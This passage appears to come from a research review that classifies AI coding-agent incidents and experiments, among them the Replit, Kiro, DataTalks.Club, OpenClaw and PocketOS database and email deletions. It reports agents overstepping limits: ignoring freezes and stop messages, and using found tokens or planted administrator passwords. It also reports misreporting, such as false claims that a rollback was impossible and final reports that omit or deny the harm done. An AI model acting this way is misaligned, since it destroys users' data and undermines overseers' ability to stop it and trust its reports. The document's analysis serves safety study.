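| Overextended authority | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
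| Failed stop or handoff | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

Boundary violations, in which the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated, are equally common in both groups. The largest difference is in "no timely intervention", where somebody can see the failure but has no real chance to stop it. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since a user who takes part in every step usually gets a chance to object. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts, because the counts reflect what journalists and users reported and the high-autonomy incidents mostly come from later years.

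Some labels also cover very different events. The 42 cases labeled "Failed stop or handoff" include a chatbot that continued its sexual advances after users objected and an agent that kept deleting email, so the total does not measure how often stop controls failed.

The modes describe what people could see, stop or undo, so they don't translate directly into sensing failures, specification gaps and mistaken expectations. In one boundary violation, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If its settings allowed purchases without confirmation, the agent met its specification and the journalist may have had a mistaken expectation. If the settings required confirmation, the agent did not meet its specification. Wang and colleagues would code either case as a boundary violation, because they compare the action with the user's understanding.

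The repositories rarely contain the facts needed to decide. According to Wang and colleagues, neither records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether an approval step existed, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### Failures without an attacker

Many reports about agents concern attacks, such as an email with hidden instructions that make an assistant leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates these from accidents. It has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. More than half (285) are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those harmed anyone.

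Of the 92 records with no adversary, 87 (95%) involved real harm. This share doesn't measure how often an agent's mistake does damage, because news outlets seldom report near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database.

The AI system itself acted in 82 of the 92 accidents, but only 38 of those 82 involved generative AI, the kind behind today's software agents. The other 44 apparently involved physical machines, since the registry contains exactly 44 records of non-generative physical machines. The most relevant figure here is therefore 38 accidents with generative agents, 34 of them harmful.

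For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed. The registry's field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Without this information, someone coding the records usually can't tell whether an agent exceeded the permissions its owner had set or acted within them.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and which labels they chose. Such a company gains when agents look dangerous, although they warn against reading the counts as a measure of risk. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent, a person or someone else's attack on the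 AI played the main part.

The registry overlaps with the corpus of Wang and colleagues. Both include the Replit deletion, and Kumar and colleagues drew on 17 types of source, including incident databases. Neither collection records how much the agents were used overall, so neither can give an incident rate.

### Coding the agent and the service separately

In most of the cases that follow, an agent sent a command and another system, such as a database host, carried it out. The agent and the other system each have their own specification, so it makes sense to code them separately.

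An agent that deletes a database against its user's instructions departs from its specification, even if its permissions allowed the deletion. The host usually meets its own specification, because it is supposed to carry out any request with valid credentials. But the host's specification has a gap if that rule relies on a false assumption, for example that whoever holds the credentials wants the data deleted.

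These cases are not a representative sample. Most became known because the owner of the data complained publicly, and a missing database is much easier to notice than a wrong entry in one.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code on request. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. The lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

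The agent was working in development, the area for unfinished code, but it could also reach the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". SFist (2025) reports that he announced separate development and production databases and better tools for undoing changes.

Lemkin had relied on a typed instruction to protect the data. Wang and colleagues argue that such a prohibition isn't a barrier, because an agent weighs it against its other instructions. After the deletion, Lemkin also seems to have relied on the agent's statement that nobody could undo it. But the loss was probably not permanent. Masad replied that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged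 what the agent told him about the deletion, because it was wrong.

In an apology that drew much of the attention, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Tom's Hardware quotes the question that prompted this confession, in which Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. A language model tends to produce an answer that fits a question like this. It can reread the commands in its transcript, but it cannot reliably determine what caused them. This agent was wrong even about the rollback, which anyone could have checked in the documentation.

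The agent departed from its specification by acting during the freeze. This was a sensing failure if the agent had misread the state of the database, or an "other fault" if it understood the situation and acted anyway. The apology doesn't show which happened, so the code is "cannot be determined". Replit's platform gets a tentative "yes" for a specification gap because it did not enforce the ordinary software practice of keeping development work away from live data.

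Lemkin was right to expect the agent to respect the freeze, because that matched the instructions. He may also have believed that an agent in development couldn't touch live data, but the accounts don't establish this.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused or contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times first reported the incident in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues add that the task was to fix a bug, and that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval that production changes normally need.

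Amazon published a rebuttal in which it blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

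The two sides also disagree about a second outage. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes the company as saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the agent still matters, because an engineer fixing a bug might not have considered deleting everything. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require the number of changes made with and without them.

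If nothing in Kiro's instructions ruled out deletion, Kiro met its specification and the accident was a specification gap, because the approval process was designed on the assumption that a second person would look at every change to production. The approval rule supports this classification independently of the outage, since it required the safeguard that was missing.

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This may mean that someone was mistaken about the engineer's permissions, but we don't know who, or whether the engineer thought Kiro would ask before deleting anything. We also can't tell from the accounts how Amazon restored the service or whether it lost any data.

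### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

The best documented case is the deletion of an online course platform, DataTalks.Club, on February 26, 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* and gave further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. The agent advised him to give the new site its own project. He told it to use the course platform's project instead, which would save perhaps $5–10 a month.

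The agent's user had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, so it started building before he had fully considered the number. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first.

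While the agent was removing duplicates one by one, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer in an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent then unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent proposed a single command, "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it run. The command removed the database, the network and the servers, and AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

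Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a backup that was invisible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev had never withdrawn the order to leave production alone, so the agent departed from its specification. A message it wrote before the deletion suggests why. In it, the agent argued that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This was true of the duplicates, but using Terraform to remove them became dangerous once the state file listed the live platform. The message is better evidence than a confession because the agent wrote it before anyone knew that something had gone wrong. The incident's code is probably "sensing failure", since the agent had the right file but treated it as a list of duplicates. One could object that Grigorev's approval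 of the command replaced his earlier order, in which case the agent did as he asked.

Terraform worked as designed. The specification gap was in Grigorev's project setup, which was safe only if nobody ran the command while live resources were on the list. Before the deletion, the agent had advised keeping the projects separate, which is evidence of this gap. Terraform and AWS both offer deletion protection, which Grigorev switched on only afterwards.

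Grigorev writes that he still believed, wrongly, that the command was removing only the new resources. He had also been wrong to expect the backups to outlive the database.

He blames himself rather than the agent. He now keeps the state file in shared storage and copies the backups to a place that Terraform doesn't manage. In the interview he argues that it is safer to deny an agent access to production than to block particular commands, because a capable agent may find another way to do the same thing.

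### OpenClaw and the ignored stop messages

Early in 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request, which Willison quotes on his weblog, included the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, so Yue had reason to trust it. Her real inbox was much larger, and she explains that its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

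Wang and colleagues report that Yue's agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue tells the agent at 6:01 p.m. not to do that, tells it at 6:02 to stop, and repeats the instruction in capitals at 6:03. The agent carries on, and a comment in its code mentions looping until everything old is gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

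If Yue's explanation is correct, the agent departed from its specification because it had lost part of it, not because it misread the inbox. That would be an "other fault". Her explanation is plausible, but the accounts don't say whether she got it from a log or from the agent. A log would show what remained of the conversation after compaction.

OpenClaw may have held the stop messages until the agent finished its current work, or the agent may have received them and continued. If OpenClaw was designed to hold messages, there could be a specification gap, and Yue would have been mistaken in expecting a message from her phone to stop the agent. If the agent received the messages and ignored them, her expectation was correct and the agent departed from the specification again. Both codes are therefore "cannot be determined".

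### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

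The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for tests, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched the files on the machine and found an access token in one unrelated to the task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used the token to delete the storage volume on Railway that held the live database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and assumed it could do little else, but it gave access to his whole account. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway assumed that anyone who sent a valid deletion request meant it. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while a program's request took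 effect at once.

Crane also relied on backups that Railway stored in the same volume as the data. At first he had to restore a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered everything. It keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, although Abdelwahab doesn't say outright that the recovered data came from them. Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

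Early reports can therefore leave a misleading record. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated register entry, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In his post, Crane wrote that he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were working again with the older data.

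Railway's deletion rule is a specification gap, and the support thread *Postgress volume lost* is good evidence for this from before the accident. In it, another customer asked for help after a deletion on April 13, eleven days earlier. An employee replied that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Because Railway had declared this limit, the code gets the note "accepted limit". Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

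The agent's part is harder to classify. When Crane asked for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. If it did guess, this was a sensing failure. But an explanation written on request after the deletion deserves no more weight than the Replit agent's apology. A transcript of what the agent had read about the volume beforehand would be far more useful.

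It is unclear which rules the agent broke. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane also mentions project rules but doesn't reproduce them. The deletion went beyond the agent's task, which was in staging, so it probably departed from the specification, but the reason for it is still "cannot be determined".

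Crane's belief about the token counts as a mistaken expectation. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could delete. He was consulting lawyers at the time and had a motive to stress Railway's failings, but Abdelwahab agrees that the token had more access than the work required.

### Tests connected to real systems

Testers can also give agents false assumptions about their surroundings. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

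If the models' instructions allowed them to attack any system they could reach, the models met their specification, and the incidents resulted from specification gaps. The assumption that every target was simulated was false, and the configuration error is evidence of this independent of the break-ins. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it judged their behaviour reckless. If the instructions covered only simulated targets, a model that mistook a real system for a simulated one had a sensing failure.

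### Codes for the agent cases

| Case | Sensing failure | Specification gap | Mistaken expectation | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Cannot be determined | Yes, tentatively, in the platform | Cannot be determined | What the agent had read before the deletion |
| Kiro, 2025 | Cannot be determined | Yes, if its instructions allowed deletion | Cannot be determined | Kiro's instructions and what the engineer expected |
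| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Yes, but disputable | Yes, in the project's setup | Yes | Whether the approval replaced the earlier order |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | No, if compaction removed the instruction; other fault | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | What survived compaction, and when the stop messages arrived |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Cannot be determined | Yes, accepted limit, in Railway's service | Yes | What the agent had read about the volume |
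| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Cannot be determined | Yes, if the instructions covered any reachable target | Cannot be determined | The wording of the instructions |

Two of these cases have a firm "yes" for mistaken expectation because Grigorev and Crane could describe what they had believed, which the people killed in robot cells could not. Specification gaps are easier to establish in the services than in the agents, because a host's rules are in its documentation, while an agent's instructions may be scattered across a system prompt, project files and a long conversation.

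In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the hosting company recovered the data from copies that the customer couldn't see. How much the customer lost therefore depended on what the host had kept, and possibly on how hard it looked. The Railway customer who lost a volume on April 13 was told that the deletion was permanent. PocketOS, whose founder had complained to a large audience, got its data back within days.

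Most of the facts missing from the table are probably recorded somewhere. An agent's transcript normally contains its instructions, the commands it ran and the output it received. According to the Financial Times, Amazon also wrote a postmortem of the Kiro outage, but only for internal use.

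## Experiments that reproduce software agents' mistakes

Experimenters write the agent's instructions, set its permissions and keep the whole transcript, so they know the facts that most incident records lack. They can also repeat a task with one thing changed. People could only argue about whether a separate production database would have prevented the Replit deletion, but an experimenter can test an agent with and without one.

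### Scripted mistakes on four database engines

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked how much the damage depends on the agent's model, the database program (or engine) and the restrictions on the agent. The deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS prompted the study. The researchers preregistered it, publicly fixing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs.

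In the first part, the researchers scripted 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table or overwriting every row, and ran them without AI on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The data belonged to an invented shop, and every 50th record was under legal hold. The researchers counted a loss as permanent if any of these protected records was still missing or altered after they had tried the database engine's own recovery tools.

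Without any preparation, the four database engines differed in the outcome of only one of 21 mistakes. When a script deleted a table inside a transaction (a group of commands that can be cancelled together) and then cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not. On each engine, between 15 and 18 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records.

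With the vendor's minimum backup setup, none did. Kaya and colleagues treat this as a check that the vendors' recipes work rather than an estimate of how much they help. They made each backup right after loading the data, and nobody placed an order between the backup and the mistake. SQLite's backup was a plain copy of the file, so a real shop would have lost every order placed since the copy. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restore.

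### Live agents on nine engines

In the second part, six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, worked as agents on nine engines in 9,468 trials. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. The results below cover the four main models under each engine's default permissions, with 432 trials per engine (431 for ClickHouse, because one recovery test did not reproduce the original damage).

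| Engine | Trials with permanent loss | Trials that lost original records |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 |

The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but the snapshots that Cassandra takes before it empties or deletes a table undid every loss. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake. The 15% figure for MySQL may be too high, because the test setup erased a change log that MySQL keeps by default and that might have helped rebuild the data.

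Most of Valkey's losses came from something like a mode error. Every connection to Valkey starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the live data, and the agents' instructions described this layout. In 23 trials the agent sent a command to empty the current database without first switching to staging, the test area. This was a sensing failure if the agent believed it was already in staging, but "other fault" fits better if it didn't know that it had to switch. A coder could check which applies, because the researchers have published the models' reasoning for each turn where the model produced any.

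Tighter permissions helped only where they blocked the command that did the damage. On Valkey and Kafka, they eliminated the loss of original records. On PostgreSQL, the number of losses stayed at 21, partly because agents denied permission to empty or drop a table sometimes deleted its rows instead. About half of these losses came from an instruction that the researchers had hidden in a support note, so they were attacks rather than accidents.

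Some agents also looked for stronger permissions. In 106 trials with restricted permissions, an agent saw an administrator password that the researchers had planted in a table, and in 24 of these it used the password. In 18 of those 24, the agent was trying to finish a change that the task had asked for but its own account could not make. The PocketOS agent had similarly used a token it found.

Only three of the seven hypotheses met their decision rules, and the support for those three is weak. Two of the results follow largely from how the researchers defined the permissions and backups. The third was that attempted damage varies more between engines than between models, with a ratio of 4.1, but the measure counted deletions that the task requested and missed some kinds of update. When Kaya and colleagues repeated the count on the tasks with hazards, including most of the missed updates,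 the ratio was 1.9 and the result was inconclusive.

### A backup missing from the list

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only protected records lost were in "orders_backup", a table holding a full copy of the orders. In 154 of these trials, the task was to tidy up the live database. The prompt named five tables that the application uses, left out the backup and ended with "Remove anything else." In the other 61, the task was to free disk space, and the agent dropped the backup because that was the easiest way to do it.

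In the clean-up task the agent met its specification, since the backup wasn't on the list. Nothing suggests that the agent misread the table's name, so this was not a sensing failure. The false assumption is that nobody needs a table the application doesn't use. The loss is not the only evidence for this. The researchers had listed a backup stored next to the data as this task's hazard before the main runs, and PocketOS had lost a backup kept in the same volume as its data six months earlier. The code is therefore "yes" for a specification gap.

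A requirement to preserve the backup is reasonable, even if the user got exactly what they asked for. The original orders survived and only the copy is missing, but people keep a backup in case something later damages the originals.

A second objection is that a competent database administrator would have asked before dropping a table with "backup" in its name. That is true, but the agents' instructions didn't tell them to ask, and they had no tool for asking. They could run commands, list tables and write a final report, and a plain-text reply ended the trial. An agent could still have kept the backup table and explained why in its report. If a deployer's instructions had required this, dropping the table would have departed from the specification.

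The disk-space task also has a gap, because its prompt told the agent to reduce "whatever is taking the most room" and didn't protect anything. The researchers planted both gaps, so the results don't measure how often real instructions contain them. The results do show that these models usually follow a flawed list, since agents in the clean-up task lost protected records in more than 80% of trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite.

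### What small models can show about larger ones

The results about engines should hold for any model, because a Cassandra snapshot works the same way whichever model sends the command. The failure rates may differ, since a stronger model might notice the name "orders_backup" and keep the table, or it might do damage that a small model can't. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the small models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks, so we can learn little from these trials about the mistakes more capable models would make.

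Model size made no clear difference within the tested range. Three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, caused permanent data loss in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of trials. The largest model was much better at ordinary tasks on MongoDB and Valkey but caused permanent loss no less often. It activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so the comparison covers a narrower range of sizes than the total parameter counts suggest.

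*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models. Older or weaker models repeated 23 reported mistakes that none of five more recent models made, so stronger models seem to avoid some mistakes. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, still caused harm in 12% of its sessions, while the other five ranged from 15% to 35% on the same tests. However, it completed only 63 of the 108 tests, mainly because a safety filter returned empty replies in 30 tests.

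### Rebuilding reported incidents

The same researchers designed a method, ROGUE-AI, to test the causes given in incident reports. AI agents rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. In the Replit version, the project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the Replit sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

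This supports the earlier coding of the Replit incident as a specification gap in the platform. But the public accounts don't say which command deleted the data, so the test shows only that a shared database can cause such a loss, not that it caused this one. No model reproduced the cloud deletions in the tests based on Kiro and DataTalks.Club, probably because the reports leave out much of the conversation that preceded the deletions.

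Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the builders designed the incidents so that a normal way of doing the task would run into the hazard.

Wang, Alam and colleagues stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step to find out why the agents took it. They made one change to what the model had read, then let the same model choose its next step again several times. The table shows four of their findings beside the nearest class. A session can appear in more than one row.

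| Finding | Sessions | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm | 63 | Specification gap |
| A warning about the hazard at least halved it, whether early or late | 53 | Sensing failure or specification gap |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message at least halved it | 32 | Other fault |
| The model caused harm repeatedly, even after a late warning | 42 | Other fault, if a rule forbade the step |

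The second row is hard to classify. It points to a specification gap if the agent could not have discovered the hazard, and to a sensing failure if the agent had the information but misunderstood the situation. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent had earlier read something that showed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard.

In one recreated incident, the agent is working with photos stored in iCloud. It copies placeholders instead of the photos, then deletes the originals. The copies pass the user's check, so the agent meets its specification, and the fault is in assuming that a passed check means the copy is complete. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code both made this mistake in all three of their sessions. They caused no harm in nine other recreated incidents.

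Warnings worked best when they gave the consequence as well as the hazard. The researchers tested them on the incidents each model had repeated most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2.5% of sessions (1 of 40) when a note after each command's output gave both the hazard and its consequence, but in 58% when the note gave only the hazard. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. When the user's message restated the rule, they still caused harm in 67% to 80%.

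### Actions outside the request

Agents can also do more than the user asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four coding products, using six models and 500 harmless tasks. The researchers counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, outside what the user had authorised. In one task, Claude Code was asked to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a file with the only copy of some live passwords, and it deleted all five.

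A separate set of 76 scenarios isolates the specification gap well, because the only change was whether the prompt included a description of what the user consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the description, but overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without it. Removing the description raised the rates for two other models from 3.9% to 15.8% and 21.1%.

The effect nearly disappeared in the full set of 500 tasks, where the researchers also varied four other features. Explicit limits lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7, differences that could be due to chance. Varying the other features adds noise but shouldn't shrink an average effect this much, so the 76 scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to wording. Qu and colleagues picked those scenarios by hand and say the results from them are an upper bound.

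The product around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. These rates may be somewhat too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 19 of the 25 verdicts of overstepping they checked.

*SNARE* (2026) extends this work to 10,000 runs and reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios adapt in order to elicit the behaviour, so ordinary tasks should trigger it less often.

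### Failures that users reported

For comparison, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied failures in ordinary use, rather than in an experiment, in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and sorted them into types, allowing several labels per issue. In training rounds, the two additional coders agreed almost perfectly with the first author, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00.

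The most common type was breaking an explicit instruction, with 221 cases (40%), followed by destructive operations (134) and bypassed permissions (100). The coders rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or configuring systems, but the researchers don't know how often people use agents for each task, so they can't say which task is riskiest.

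Under the coding rule, most of the 221 broken instructions count as sensing failures or other faults. Specification gaps may still be common, because users are more likely to complain when an agent ignores a clear order than when their own order was incomplete.

The reports include both sensing failures and specification gaps. One agent trusted a project file that was eight days out of date and proposed deleting working code, which would count as a sensing failure. Another set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data, and the user didn't notice for six months. Nobody seems to have given the agent a budget, so this looks like a specification gap. The study can't isolate either kind of failure because it has no matched runs without the suspected cause.

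### Reports that mislead people

None of these experiments isolates mistaken expectations, because none had human users. The closest evidence is how often an agent's own report could mislead someone about what it had done. In the tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

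Kaya and colleagues found a much lower figure. Agents omitted or denied the damage in at least 26 of 616 written reports. The researchers accepted any report that named the changed object, even if the rest was misleading. Another 123 damaging trials ended with no report, nearly always because the agent ran out of turns.

Researchers could measure mistaken expectations directly by asking people what an agent is about to do and comparing their answers with its instructions and permissions. The experiments on pauses in a robot's movement used a similar method.

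### Asking before acting

OpenHands' low rate suggests that asking first prevents many out-of-scope actions. Asking did not seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and the other products 69.9% to 73.5%. But the products also differ in other ways that could explain these results.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested confirmation more directly. In some sessions, a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions and approved only what the task had asked for. Each of the five models ran 27 such sessions, and none caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of the 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

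A real person is a less reliable safeguard than this simulated user, which always had correct information about what the task covered. A confirmation step prevents harm only if the person understands what they are approving. Grigorev approved the command that deleted his course platform because he believed it would remove only duplicates.

Neither study tests whether an agent notices that a request is ambiguous and chooses to ask. Researchers could test this with the backup task by giving the agent a way to ask questions, then counting how often it asks about the backup and how often it asks about tables that nobody needs. An agent that asks about everything would protect the backup at first, but people might soon start approving its requests without reading them.

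### Editing the same files at once

Experiments on simultaneous editing have so far used agents working with other agents. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents announce which file they are working on so that others can avoid it. Its main runs had no semantic conflicts, which are edits that fit together as text but contradict each other in meaning. According to the paper, an earlier system that merged edits character by character had conflict rates of 5–10%.

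In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log of who was doing what. The share of work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. A tracker kept in an ordinary file lost some entries when several agents wrote to it at once.

Both experiments change what an agent knows about the others' work, so they are mainly relevant to sensing failures. The result may not hold for agents working with people, who often edit a file without announcing it. An agent that relied on announcements would then be wrong about what the file contains. If its designers had assumed that everyone would announce their edits, that would be a specification gap as well.

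Some scenarios by Qu and colleagues come closer to this situation. They concern the interval between checking something and acting on it, when another person's edit could make the check out of date. In one set of runs, Claude Code overstepped in 73% of these scenarios and OpenHands in none. But human reviewers traced all the false alarms they found to this group, where the automatic check for overstepping could flag a run just because no files were left to inspect. The 73% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often an agent acts on outdated information.

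## Which failure classes carry over to software agents

An emergency stop on a robot usually cuts the power to its motors, while a stop command to an agent may be only another message for it to read, so the command may be less dependable despite the shared name. We need to compare how the failures happen to find out which lessons from robot accidents apply to agents.

### The transfer test

A mechanism known from robot accidents carries over fully if it passes three checks:

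1. A documented agent incident has the same causal structure.
2. The safeguard that protects people from it in robot cells has a working counterpart for agents.
3. No difference between robots and agents breaks the match.

Two failures have the same causal structure if the same kind of assumption fails in the same way. The platform at the Nebraska meat-packing plant treated anything that broke its light beam as a box. Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database, treated any valid deletion request as proof that the sender wanted the data gone. In both cases the designers assumed only the intended cause could produce the signal.

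A mechanism that passes only the first check is still a useful warning, but designers will need a different remedy.

The first check requires good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about tools among what investigators need to identify causes, and most public cases lack at least one of these. Automated analysis doesn't yet make up for the missing information. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the best AI judges identified the responsible agent in a group 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. The matches below therefore rely mainly on experiments and on cases where the people or companies involved published details.

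### Pauses and stops

Several people may have died because they mistook a waiting robot for one that was switched off. The closest equivalent for a software agent is a run paused for approval. The person reviewing it believes that nothing will happen until they answer.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this belief on six open-source frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results don't depend on any model's choices. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and in all five the request paused only its own branch of the work. Any other action in the same step, such as sending an email, went ahead during the pause, and a rejection came too late to prevent it. In 1,000 random workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran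 during the pause, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

The reviewer may have a mistaken expectation, depending on what counts as the specification. LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as pausing the workflow, not one branch. If that description is the specification, the reviewer is right and the framework has an "other fault". If the specification is what the developers meant the code to do, the reviewer may be wrong. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether each behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

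The leak also occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with real language models. But in more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the conditions for a leak did not arise. Khan's 13 public incident reports describe other failures, in resuming and cancelling runs. There is therefore good experimental evidence for the pause mechanism, but no documented incident.

Failed stops are better documented. Summer Yue's messages did not stop OpenClaw from deleting her email. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians out in error while staff tried to stop it. In all six frameworks Khan tested, an action could still take effect after the user was told the run had been cancelled, typically because the tool was running in a separate thread that the cancellation did not reach.

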